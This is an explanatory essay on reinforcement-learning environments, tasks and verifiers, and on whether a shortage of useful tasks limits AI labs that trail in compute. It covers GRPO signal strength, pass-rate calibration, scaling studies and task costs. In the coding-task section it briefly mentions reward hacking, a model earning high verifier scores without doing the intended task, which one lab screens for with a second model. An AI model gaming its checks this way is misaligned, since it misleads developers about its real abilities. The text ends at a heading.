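# Reinforcement-learning environments and verifiers as limits on AI labs that trail in compute

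## What are reinforcement-learning environments, tasks and verifiers?

A reinforcement-learning environment is a software setting in which an AI model practises during training, such as a code repository or a working copy of a spreadsheet program. Developers add tasks to the environment and give each one a verifier, an automatic procedure that scores the model's attempts. This practice is now central to how the leading AI labs train their models, and it requires a supply of tasks as well as computing power ("compute"). If one lab has ten times the compute of another, can a shortage of tasks keep its models from being correspondingly better?

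Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute and capabilities, reports a ratio of that size in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Labs at the capability frontier, like Anthropic, are leaders, and labs that trail it, usually with less compute, are followers. Followers include most Chinese labs, labs elsewhere that release open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and some Western companies that trail despite having plenty of compute.

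The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, over the same period and for the same use. The capability gap is the difference in what the two labs' best models can do, measured by benchmark scores. The time-equivalent lead is the same gap measured as the months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, and 8 points behind on its index of benchmark results, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the frontier speeds up, the gap in points can grow while the gap in months stays the same.

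### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and distillation

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a large body of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more likely. The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to write tasks or build graders. Reflection, a Western open-weight lab, pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi used 30 trillion for the larger of the two models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

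Reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model, usually after a short phase of imitating worked examples. The model attempts a task, the verifier scores the attempt, and the training program makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Reflection generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on 10,500 graphics processors, from a pool of nearly one million tasks, or roughly a hundred rollouts per task. A lab can buy more processors to run more rollouts, but it then has to decide which tasks to use them on.

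Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It suits followers because the leader has already trained the stronger model, and it needs much less data than pretraining. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Smaller students do worse, however. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold, and expects followers to still need their own environments and reinforcement learning.

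### One coding task, step by step

One task in Xiaomi's report is a bug in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. A form field made up of several subfields ignores that some of them are required. To turn such a bug into a training task, engineers first reconstruct the repository as it stood just before the fix. They package it with its dependencies in a container, an isolated bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine. Xiaomi keeps the project's history up to that point and deletes the later history because it contains the fix.

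The prompt is a description of the bug. Xiaomi uses the original issue report if it is complete enough. Otherwise, Xiaomi instructs a language model to write a description from the known fix without details that would reveal the solution.

The verifier has two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the broken code and must pass once the bug is fixed. The "pass-to-pass" tests cover what already worked and must keep passing. Before accepting a task, Xiaomi's engineers run both sets with and without the known fix, and require consistent results across eight reruns.

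The model then attempts each task many times. Xiaomi runs 16 rollouts on each prompt and uses 1,568 prompts in each training step, or about 25,000 rollouts per step. In each rollout the model reads files, runs commands, looks at the output and edits the code, producing roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. At Reflection the median rollout takes about 12 minutes, and about 2% take longer than an hour.

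When a rollout ends, Reflection's system copies the submitted change into a separate container and runs the tests there. If all the tests pass, a second model inspects the change for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task intended. A change that passes both checks scores 1 for correctness, and any other change scores 0. Reflection also subtracts a small penalty for length. The scores of the whole group then determine how the weights change.

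### What an office task changes

A task might instead be to build a pivot table of revenue by region from a raw dataset, an example from Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs. The environment is then a copy of a spreadsheet program, and building a faithful copy takes far more work than checking out a repository. But one such environment may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly holds one. Xiaomi has teams of AI agents write local imitations of office software that reproduce its operations, file formats and error messages. These imitations run offline and reset to a fixed starting state after each rollout.

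A program can check a pivot table against a right answer, but it can't check a report or slide deck that way, so these need a different kind of verifier. Each of Reflection's office tasks contains an instruction in the voice of a manager, two to five reference documents and a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. A judging model opens the finished files, checks the calculations against the sources and marks each criterion separately. The attempt scores 1 if the weighted total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rubrics in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, have 3 to 30 criteria and average about 11. Many of the criteria include an expected value, some with a tolerance.

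The lab chooses the threshold. A stricter one can turn most of the same attempts from passes into failures, and the share that passes determines how much the model can learn from the task.

### From scores to a weight update

The reason lies in the update rule. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and Reflection trains Beam with a variant of it. For each task the program collects a group of rollouts with scores r₁, r₂ and so on, and gives each rollout an advantage:

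advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The program then changes the probability of every token in a rollout in proportion to the rollout's advantage, raising it if the advantage is positive and lowering it if the advantage is negative.

With 64 rollouts, the number the DeepSeek researchers used, 16 passes give a mean score of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every score equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The rule then can't rank the solutions, even if they are quite different, and the scores don't change the weights.

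How often this happens depends on the pass rate p, the share of rollouts on a task that the verifier marks as successful. If rollouts are independent, the probability that a group of 64 has no successes is (1 − p)⁶⁴, and the probability that it has no failures is p⁶⁴.

| Pass rate | Groups of 64 with identical scores | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% (all fail) | 0.03 |
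| 2% | 27% (all fail) | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 50% | practically none | 0.50 |
| 70% | practically none | 0.46 |
| 98% | 27% (all pass) | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 94% (all pass) | 0.03 |

The strength of the learning signal follows the standard deviation in the last column. If a share p of the rollouts in a large group pass, each passing rollout has an advantage of √((1−p)/p). Multiplying the share by the advantage gives √(p(1−p)), which is the standard deviation. A rare success gets a large advantage, but not large enough to make up for being rare. The signal is strongest when the model succeeds half the time, as *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) also points out. When the pass rate is near zero, the signal is also noisy, because the whole update depends on the one or two attempts that happened to succeed. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) starts from this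 problem.

Measurements broadly agree with the algebra. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, measured the weight updates from individual maths prompts and found that prompts of intermediate difficulty produced larger updates than trivial or intractable ones. Among prompts with equal pass rates, those on which the model was less certain of its next tokens produced larger updates.

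A lab can partly make up for poorly matched tasks by using more compute to run more attempts on the hard ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) does this by giving difficult prompts larger groups of rollouts. But the number of rollouts needed rises steeply with difficulty. A task with a 0.1% pass rate needs about 1,300 rollouts to bring the chance that they all fail down to 27%, twenty times as many as a task with a 2% pass rate. A lab that leads in compute can therefore train on somewhat harder tasks than one that trails, but doing so takes much more compute.

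### Keeping tasks at the edge of ability

Developers therefore calibrate task difficulty. Several of the people Barber and Denain heard from want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested that a lab might drop a task when its pass rate reaches around 70% and move on to harder ones. By the formula, a 70% task still gives nearly the full signal, so that cut-off presumably reflects a judgement that the same compute is more useful on other tasks. It also helps to include some tasks at 30%, some at 5% and some at zero, because tasks the model can't solve at first may become learnable later in the same run.

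A task that no model has solved may be hard or may be broken. Reflection discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed in all of a fixed number of attempts, though it acknowledged that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible. This filter presumably removed some of the hardest valid tasks along with the broken ones. Across all domains, Reflection filtered several million tasks for quality and difficulty and kept nearly one million.

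Whether a task is too hard or too easy depends on the model, and training changes the model. At the start of Beam's run the model reliably solved roughly 10% of its competitive-programming problems; by the end it solved roughly 70%. Reflection added a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through the run. In *DAPO* (2025), an earlier open system, the number of prompts that the model always answered correctly kept rising throughout training. DAPO sampled more prompts than it needed and discarded those with pass rates of 0 or 1, which keeps every batch useful but uses compute on the discarded rollouts. Wu and colleagues tried to predict the useless prompts beforehand, and for one 7-billion-parameter model they cut the rollouts from 13.1 million to 3.9 million with similar test scores. Their method saves compute but does not add tasks, so a pool that the model has fully mastered still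 needs replacing. *A-RSI* (2026) proposes an alarm for this, triggered when fewer prompts produce non-zero advantages.

The zero comes from the group-relative rule, not the task, so other methods can sometimes extract more from the same task. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained small models only on maths problems that the original model had solved eight times out of eight. Ordinary GRPO still raised the average test score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 35.8 to 38.7. Adding deliberately wrong solutions to each group, to restore a contrast between right and wrong, raised it to 41.2. At the other extreme, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a way to learn from a group of eight failures by using what went wrong as guidance. Such methods get more training out of a pool of tasks, but it is hard to tell from experiments on models this small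 whether they would get enough for a frontier model.

### From mathematics to office work and longer projects

The first large wave of such training, which began with OpenAI's o1, used maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Maths tasks were easy to set up because they need only a question and an answer, and often no environment. One of Barber and Denain's sources thought the share of maths tasks might now be shrinking, and another said that they carry over less well to other abilities. Growth has moved to business workflows such as filing an expense report or updating customer records.

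Labs that trail in compute report training on a wide range of tasks. Reflection trained on code, mathematics, science questions, command-line work, web search and office documents. Its largest office sectors were finance and insurance, health care, and professional services. Xiaomi also trained on visual design and cybersecurity. A lab does not necessarily need tasks for every skill it wants. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 over a stretch of training that contained no search tasks.

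Tasks are also getting longer. Reflection's agents remove an entire feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it across many files. Xiaomi's agents lengthen coding tasks by adding requirements and dependencies between components. As tasks get longer, so do rollouts. In about one in five of Beam's training steps, at least one contributing rollout had run for more than six hours.

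## When does reinforcement learning run short of useful tasks before it runs short of compute?

A lab that keeps training a model on a fixed pool of tasks eventually gains very little from more compute. With small models this can happen within a few hundred training steps, after which new tasks help far more than extra compute. The training method and the pretrained model can also cause a plateau, and the experiments meant to separate these causes from a shortage of tasks use models much smaller than those at the frontier.

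### Performance against compute on a fixed pool

The most systematic measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a public set of 53,000 maths problems, of which they kept 1,000 aside for testing. The pool never grew, so more compute meant more passes through the same problems. The pass rate on the held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

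R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, R_C is the pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the pass rate before training. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never reaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

For their best recipe, ScaleRL, the researchers measured B at about 2. With B = 2, the formula gives these shares of the possible gain, A − R₀:

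| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 8% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 30 | 99.9% |

If two labs train the same model on the same tasks, a tenfold difference in compute can therefore make a large difference in results or almost none. When the follower stops at C_mid, it gets 50% of the gain and the leader gets 99%. When the follower uses three times C_mid, it gets 90% and the leader gets 99.9%.

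The researchers also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results over the next 50,000.

Several changes raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Two newer update rules reached ceilings well above that of DAPO's rule. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches. A much larger pretrained model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. The ceiling also depended on the choice of tasks. It rose when the researchers left out problems on which every rollout scored the same, and again when they permanently retired problems whose pass rate had reached 90%.

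Other changes mostly affected speed. Generating rollouts continuously, which left processors idle less often, reached nearly the same ceiling sooner. The division between changes that affect the ceiling and changes that affect speed isn't sharp, though. When the researchers took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions ended at a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. This was true even of numerical precision, which had made a large difference in a weaker recipe.

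Khatri and colleagues did not vary the number of tasks, so A is the ceiling for one combination of model, method and pool, rather than a limit that the tasks alone impose. The pool stayed useful for quite a long time. Their longest run had 7,400 steps and used larger batches than their standard 48 problems with 16 rollouts each. Even the standard batch size would have meant about seven passes through the pool, or over 100 rollouts per problem.

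About 50,000 maths problems were enough for 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used that many GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. Runs have since grown. If all of Reflection's processors ran throughout the four weeks of Beam's run, they would have supplied about 7 million GPU-hours.

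### What new tasks add once the old ones stop working

Researchers can test whether tasks are the limit by taking a model that has stopped improving and changing only its training tasks. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the chip company NVIDIA. The model had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 tasks in maths, coding, science and logic. Only about a quarter of those tasks still produced a mixture of passes and failures. The model learned nothing from the rest, which it either always solved or always failed.

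Lu and colleagues then added more than 700,000 tasks that a stronger model had made from textbooks and online forums. About 70% of them gave mixed results. Over another 1,100 GPU-hours, training with the new tasks steadily raised scores on 15 benchmarks, while training on the old ones alone barely changed them. The difference was largest in science, where the old pool had few tasks. Science scores rose 3.48 points with the new tasks and 0.13 points without them.

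*RLVE* (2025) started from the same model but used environments that generate problems and adjust their difficulty as the model improves. The average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing on the original tasks added only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours, so the new problems raised the score about 22 times as much per GPU-hour. A lab in this position is short of tasks, and tripling its compute would hardly help.

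Stronger models may also run out of useful tasks sooner. The recipe that had improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over two thousand steps stopped improving a 4-billion-parameter one after about 300. After that point, more training on the old tasks lowered the average score by 0.79 points, while adding the new tasks raised it by 2.27. This is expected if the stronger model could already solve more of the tasks when training began. But the two models also differed in their earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength.

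In another comparison, Lu and colleagues trained the original 4-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, either on the old tasks alone or on the old and new tasks together. The model did better with both sets at every stage. It can hardly have exhausted what it could learn from the old tasks in 200 steps, so the advantage presumably came from the difficulty or variety of the new tasks and had little to do with their number.

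### Too few tasks, too little variety, or too little difficulty

If the pool of tasks is too small, the model repeats the same tasks until it has mastered them. More tasks of the same kind would fix this.

Too little variety is harder to notice, because the model may keep improving on the kinds of task it practises while its scores elsewhere stall. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* therefore distinguishes the score on tasks like those in training from transfer, which is the score on independently written tasks the model has never seen. A lab with a million bug fixes from a dozen repositories has plenty of tasks but may still get poor transfer.

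A pool can also be large and varied but too easy, and then only harder tasks bring back the signal.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effects of the number and variety of tasks separately. They trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, starting from 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 rollouts per task-environment pair. They then varied one of these at a time over a 32-fold range. When they varied environments or tasks, they kept the number of rollouts and updates the same, so compute hardly changed.

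Their measure of error is L = −log(success rate on held-out tasks). For each quantity D they fitted

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

where L∞ is the error that would remain however large D became, K is a constant, and α says how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as D grows. For the 8-billion-parameter model on maths and coding, a tenfold increase works out as follows:

| What increases tenfold | α | Fall in the removable error |
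|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 61% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% |
| Rollouts per pairing | 0.11 | 22% |

Rollouts ranked last of the three, even though only they used much more compute. With compute equalised, the exponent for rollouts fell to 0.07–0.08. The researchers found the same order in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject they tried. They stand by the order but do not expect the exact values to carry over to other settings.

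Adding tasks had almost no effect when there were few environments. Two runs of the 8-billion-parameter model used the same amount of compute but ended 14 percentage points apart, only because they divided it differently among environments, tasks and rollouts.

An environment also has to differ substantially from the others to be worth this much. Outside maths, He and colleagues compared new worlds, such as an unfamiliar repository, application or website, with structural variants of a world already in the pool, such as a changed tool interface. The exponent was 0.44 for new worlds, 0.28 for structural variants and 0.07 when only the content inside an otherwise identical environment changed. A follower therefore can't get most of the benefit by making many small variations of one spreadsheet program.

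But the same experiments show that good tasks can only partly help a lab with little compute. The best allocation was at most 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the common practice of adding rollouts, a gain far smaller than a tenfold compute gap. The fitted rule implies that a lab with ten times the compute should use only about 2.2 times as many environments and 1.9 times as many tasks, and use the rest for a larger model and more rollouts. If this held at the frontier, the leader's need for tasks would grow much more slowly than its compute, but that is a large extrapolation from models of 14 billion parameters or fewer.

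Smaller studies also mostly suggest that variety helps, though their evidence is weaker. *Forge* (2026) compared training on ten types of optimisation problem with training on three. The broader mixture had 3.3 times less data per type and scored only slightly higher on unfamiliar benchmarks, at 53.6 against 53.0. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on unfamiliar maths tests than one trained on 25,000 real coding problems. The two sets differed in origin as well as variety, so either could be the cause.

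*CUA-Gym* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, keeping the number of demonstrations at 3,000 while raising the number of computer-use environments from 10 to 80. Performance improved modestly. However, the models in this experiment learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, so the result provides little direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear how quickly the benefit of extra environments fades. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes two projects in which performance rose steeply at first and then flattened as environments were added. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 4-billion-parameter model, based on a larger gain from going from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the second should produce a smaller gain even if every environment helped equally.

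### Reusing tasks, and plateaus with other causes

Labs can postpone a shortage by changing how they use old tasks. Yang and colleagues add wrong solutions to problems the model has already mastered. By step 80 of one run, they had found 443 more mastered problems and added wrong solutions to those too. The model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 22% to 33% over the same steps. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes another method, which starts the model partway through one of its own failed attempts and requires it to recover. Improvement from this method also plateaued after a while, but collecting fresh failures from the improved model brought further gains.

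New tasks won't help with every plateau. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues that at small scale reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the pretrained model already has. Once it has reinforced nearly all the success the model could produce, little is left to gain. Training logs give some indication of whether a lab needs new tasks. If the rollouts in most groups all get the same score, the tasks no longer give a signal. If scores within groups still vary but the average has stopped rising, the pretrained model or the training method is the more likely limit. The NVIDIA model clearly had the first problem, since three-quarters of its tasks gave identical scores. Khatri and colleagues got a higher ceiling from a larger model on the same kind of training, which suggests that the second problem is common too.

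### How much recent progress came from reinforcement learning?

A shortage of tasks can limit the capability gap only to the extent that models improve through reinforcement learning. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. They attribute all of OpenAI's gains over 18 months to post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) and to more reinforcement-learning compute.

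Data that OpenAI has since published mostly support them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) disclosed the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. If capabilities rise while the loss stays flat, something other than pretraining must be responsible.

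The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, at the end of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

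Pretraining then began to improve again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI succeeded in scaling up pretraining after two years of failed attempts, and then applied the research it had accumulated. If so, reinforcement learning accounted for such a large share of OpenAI's progress partly because its pretraining had stalled. Kourabi and Patel themselves say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining over the same period.

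OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz considers this possible but unlikely.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) comes closest to measuring how much of trailing labs' progress is independent of better pretraining. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI's combined benchmark measure) from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained version. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) was independent of better pretraining. Measuring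 perplexity on code, web pages or other text made little difference to the result.

This 52% would include distillation from stronger models and longer reasoning at the time of use, as well as reinforcement learning. But it leaves out whatever these labs gained when they first adopted reinforcement learning, because every model in the sample was already a reasoning model.

That first step seems to have been large. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Labs made several changes at about that time, including heavier reinforcement learning and longer reasoning during use, and their effects are hard to separate. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working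 code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the speed-up was partly confined to the kinds of task that labs trained models on, which is consistent with a shortage of varied tasks at the frontier.

In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both accelerations could be explained by the labs starting large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to its use of coding agents in its own research. Public benchmark scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

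Pachocki thinks post-training and other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. This is compatible with large gains from reinforcement learning, because a better pretrained model can succeed at more tasks and so learn from them. But it makes the shares hard to interpret, because some of what looks like progress from tasks depends on a pretrained model that a lab with less compute may not have.

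Still, something other than total compute probably limited reinforcement learning at some labs. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that the Chinese developer Qwen used about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that ratio, a lab could double its post-training compute by diverting a twentieth of its pretraining compute. These labs had not done so, which suggests they were short of something else, perhaps tasks, engineering skill or confidence in the method.

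### How efficiently does reinforcement learning use compute?

Ord has argued that extra reinforcement learning gives poor returns in any case. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains his argument and responds to it. Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing accuracy on the AIME competition as compute rises about a hundredfold. Letting the finished model reason for longer raised accuracy from around 20% to 80%, while using more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so raising accuracy from 20% to 80% that way would take twice as many factors of ten, or a 10,000-fold increase in compute instead of a hundredfold one. Ord found the later results for o3 and GPT-5 broadly consistent with this.

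The estimate depends on how one reads the charts. The second line rises 33 points where the first rises 60, and using that ratio instead of rounding it to one half gives a factor of about 4,000. Epoch AI objects that the charts have few data points and that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. It also points to Khatri and colleagues, whose recipe had more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO on comparable tests. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one. However, those experiments were much smaller than o1, and a straight line can describe only part of an S-shaped curve, so the same method looks efficient in the middle of the curve and wasteful near its ceiling.

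Epoch AI also thinks labs have probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, largely through better and more diverse tasks and environments. If so, Ord's figure describes the returns to compute with the tasks OpenAI had in 2024, and a lab with better tasks would get more from the same processors. He and colleagues found a 14-point difference between runs that used equal compute, which makes this plausible. But Epoch AI does not measure how much the tasks contributed at a frontier lab.

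Epoch AI agrees with the other side that when a model can already solve a problem with enough reasoning, adding reasoning time often uses compute more efficiently than adding reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by enabling models to use longer outputs productively. So a lab that trails in compute but has excellent environments still has to pay for long outputs, both in training and each time someone uses the model.

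Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how long that cost will last. Ord expects it to persist, but Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% accuracy in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. The later model charged more per token, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. If prices fell at Epoch AI's general rate, a capability that is ten times too expensive for a trailing lab to offer today would become affordable in 12 to 17 months.

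## What do environments and tasks cost beside the compute spent on them?

In early 2026 labs typically paid $200 to $2,000 for a task, often more than the cost of the compute used on it in a single training run. But labs seem to spend far less in total on environments than on compute. At Anthropic the share was perhaps 5%. Good environments may still be scarce, because managing the experts who write tasks and checking their work is slow, and extra money speeds it up only a little.

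### The case for paying thousands of dollars per task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that labs should pay much more for each task. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, which sells environments to labs. With a fixed budget, a lab can get many cheap tasks, generated by a program or written quickly by low-paid contractors, or a few carefully made ones that cover more varied work and give a more informative score. Erdil and colleagues think the choice depends on how much compute the lab will spend on each task.

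They start with the length of a rollout. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, an attempt ran to about 20,000 tokens, but in their experience frontier training tasks already averaged about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. For the price they used $15 per million output tokens, which was what xAI charged outside customers for its Grok 4 model. Their reasoning is that a lab that trains on its processors gives up the chance to sell the same computing time to customers. They took 64 rollouts per task from DeepSeek-R1's training:

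500,000 tokens × 64 rollouts × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task per run

Labs also reuse tasks across research and production runs, and five uses bring the compute spent on a task to $2,400. For the 100,000-token rollouts of August 2025, the same method gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs. Erdil and colleagues therefore thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task.

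Erdil and colleagues argue that a lab spending $2,400 of compute on a task saves little by buying a poor task for $100, and may waste the compute. The argument assumes that tasks and compute are complements, so each is worth less without the other. They predicted that spending per task would rise in proportion to compute per task, and that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They also expected labs to move from generated tasks and low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on the work. Mechanize would gain if labs followed this advice.

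### How much compute does a task really use?

Ryan Greenblatt gives a lower figure in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). Greenblatt guesses that a long software-engineering rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that a lab might run 100 to 1,000 of them per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. Mechanize's five runs of 64 rollouts make 320, well within Greenblatt's range for the number of rollouts, so the two estimates differ mainly in the cost of one rollout, which Mechanize puts at $7.50.

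One reason to expect a lower cost is that API prices (what outside customers pay to use a model) include a mark-up over the lab's compute costs. Greenblatt thinks this mark-up could easily account for a factor of three. Anthropic's accounts make that plausible. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That apparently covers training as well as serving customers, so serving alone must have cost less.

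Rollouts may also be shorter than Mechanize expected, because labs train on many smaller tasks that need little reasoning. The table shows how much each change matters.

| Assumptions | One rollout | 64 rollouts | 320 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize: 500,000 tokens at $15 per million | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| Same length, a third of the price | $2.50 | $160 | $800 |
| 100,000 tokens at $15 per million | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
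| 100,000 tokens, a third of the price | $0.50 | $32 | $160 |
| Greenblatt's higher cost per rollout | $1.00 | $64 | $320 |
| Greenblatt's lower cost per rollout | $0.10 | $6 | $32 |

With both changes, the total falls from $2,400 to $160.

Reports from trailing labs fit the lower figures better. Xiaomi's coding rollouts in 2026 were 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, well below 500,000. Reflection's Beam run used at most about 7 million GPU-hours on nearly one million tasks, or roughly 7 per task. If a GPU-hour costs $3, that is about $21 per task and 21 cents per rollout, near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. The leaders may use larger models and longer rollouts, so their costs could be several times higher.

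The mark-up is a weaker objection than it looks, because a lab that must turn customers away loses the full price it could have charged for each hour it spends on training. The hour costs much less if the lab has idle processors. Mechanize's assumption therefore fits leaders with more demand than they can serve better than it fits followers with few paying users.

### How much better does an expensive task have to be?

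Even if tasks and compute are complementary, a lab need not spend similar amounts on each. A Ferrari needs good tyres, but they cost a small fraction of the price of the car. How much it is worth spending on better tasks depends on how much more the model learns from them.

Suppose a lab with a fixed budget can buy tasks for $100 or $1,000 each, and that what the model learns from different tasks adds up. If the lab spends $2,400 on compute for each task, the full cost is $2,500 with the cheap task and $3,400 with the expensive one, so the expensive task is worth buying if the model learns at least 1.4 times as much from it. If the lab spends only $160 on compute, the full costs are $260 and $1,160, and the model has to learn about 4.5 times as much from the expensive task. At $21 of compute, it has to learn more than eight times as much.

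So Mechanize's advice is good for a lab that runs long rollouts on every task and reuses its tasks often, but much less convincing for a lab that uses each task briefly. By the same reasoning, a lab with less compute per task should buy cheaper tasks.

There is little public evidence on how much more a model learns from a $1,000 task than from a $100 one. He et al. found that adding entirely new settings helped much more than adding variants of old ones, which favours paying for original work, though a task's price doesn't measure its originality. The generated problems in *RLVE* cost little each, and they still got a small model improving again after it had stopped. Those were reasoning problems that a program can produce and check, so the result may not extend to office work.

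### What labs pay

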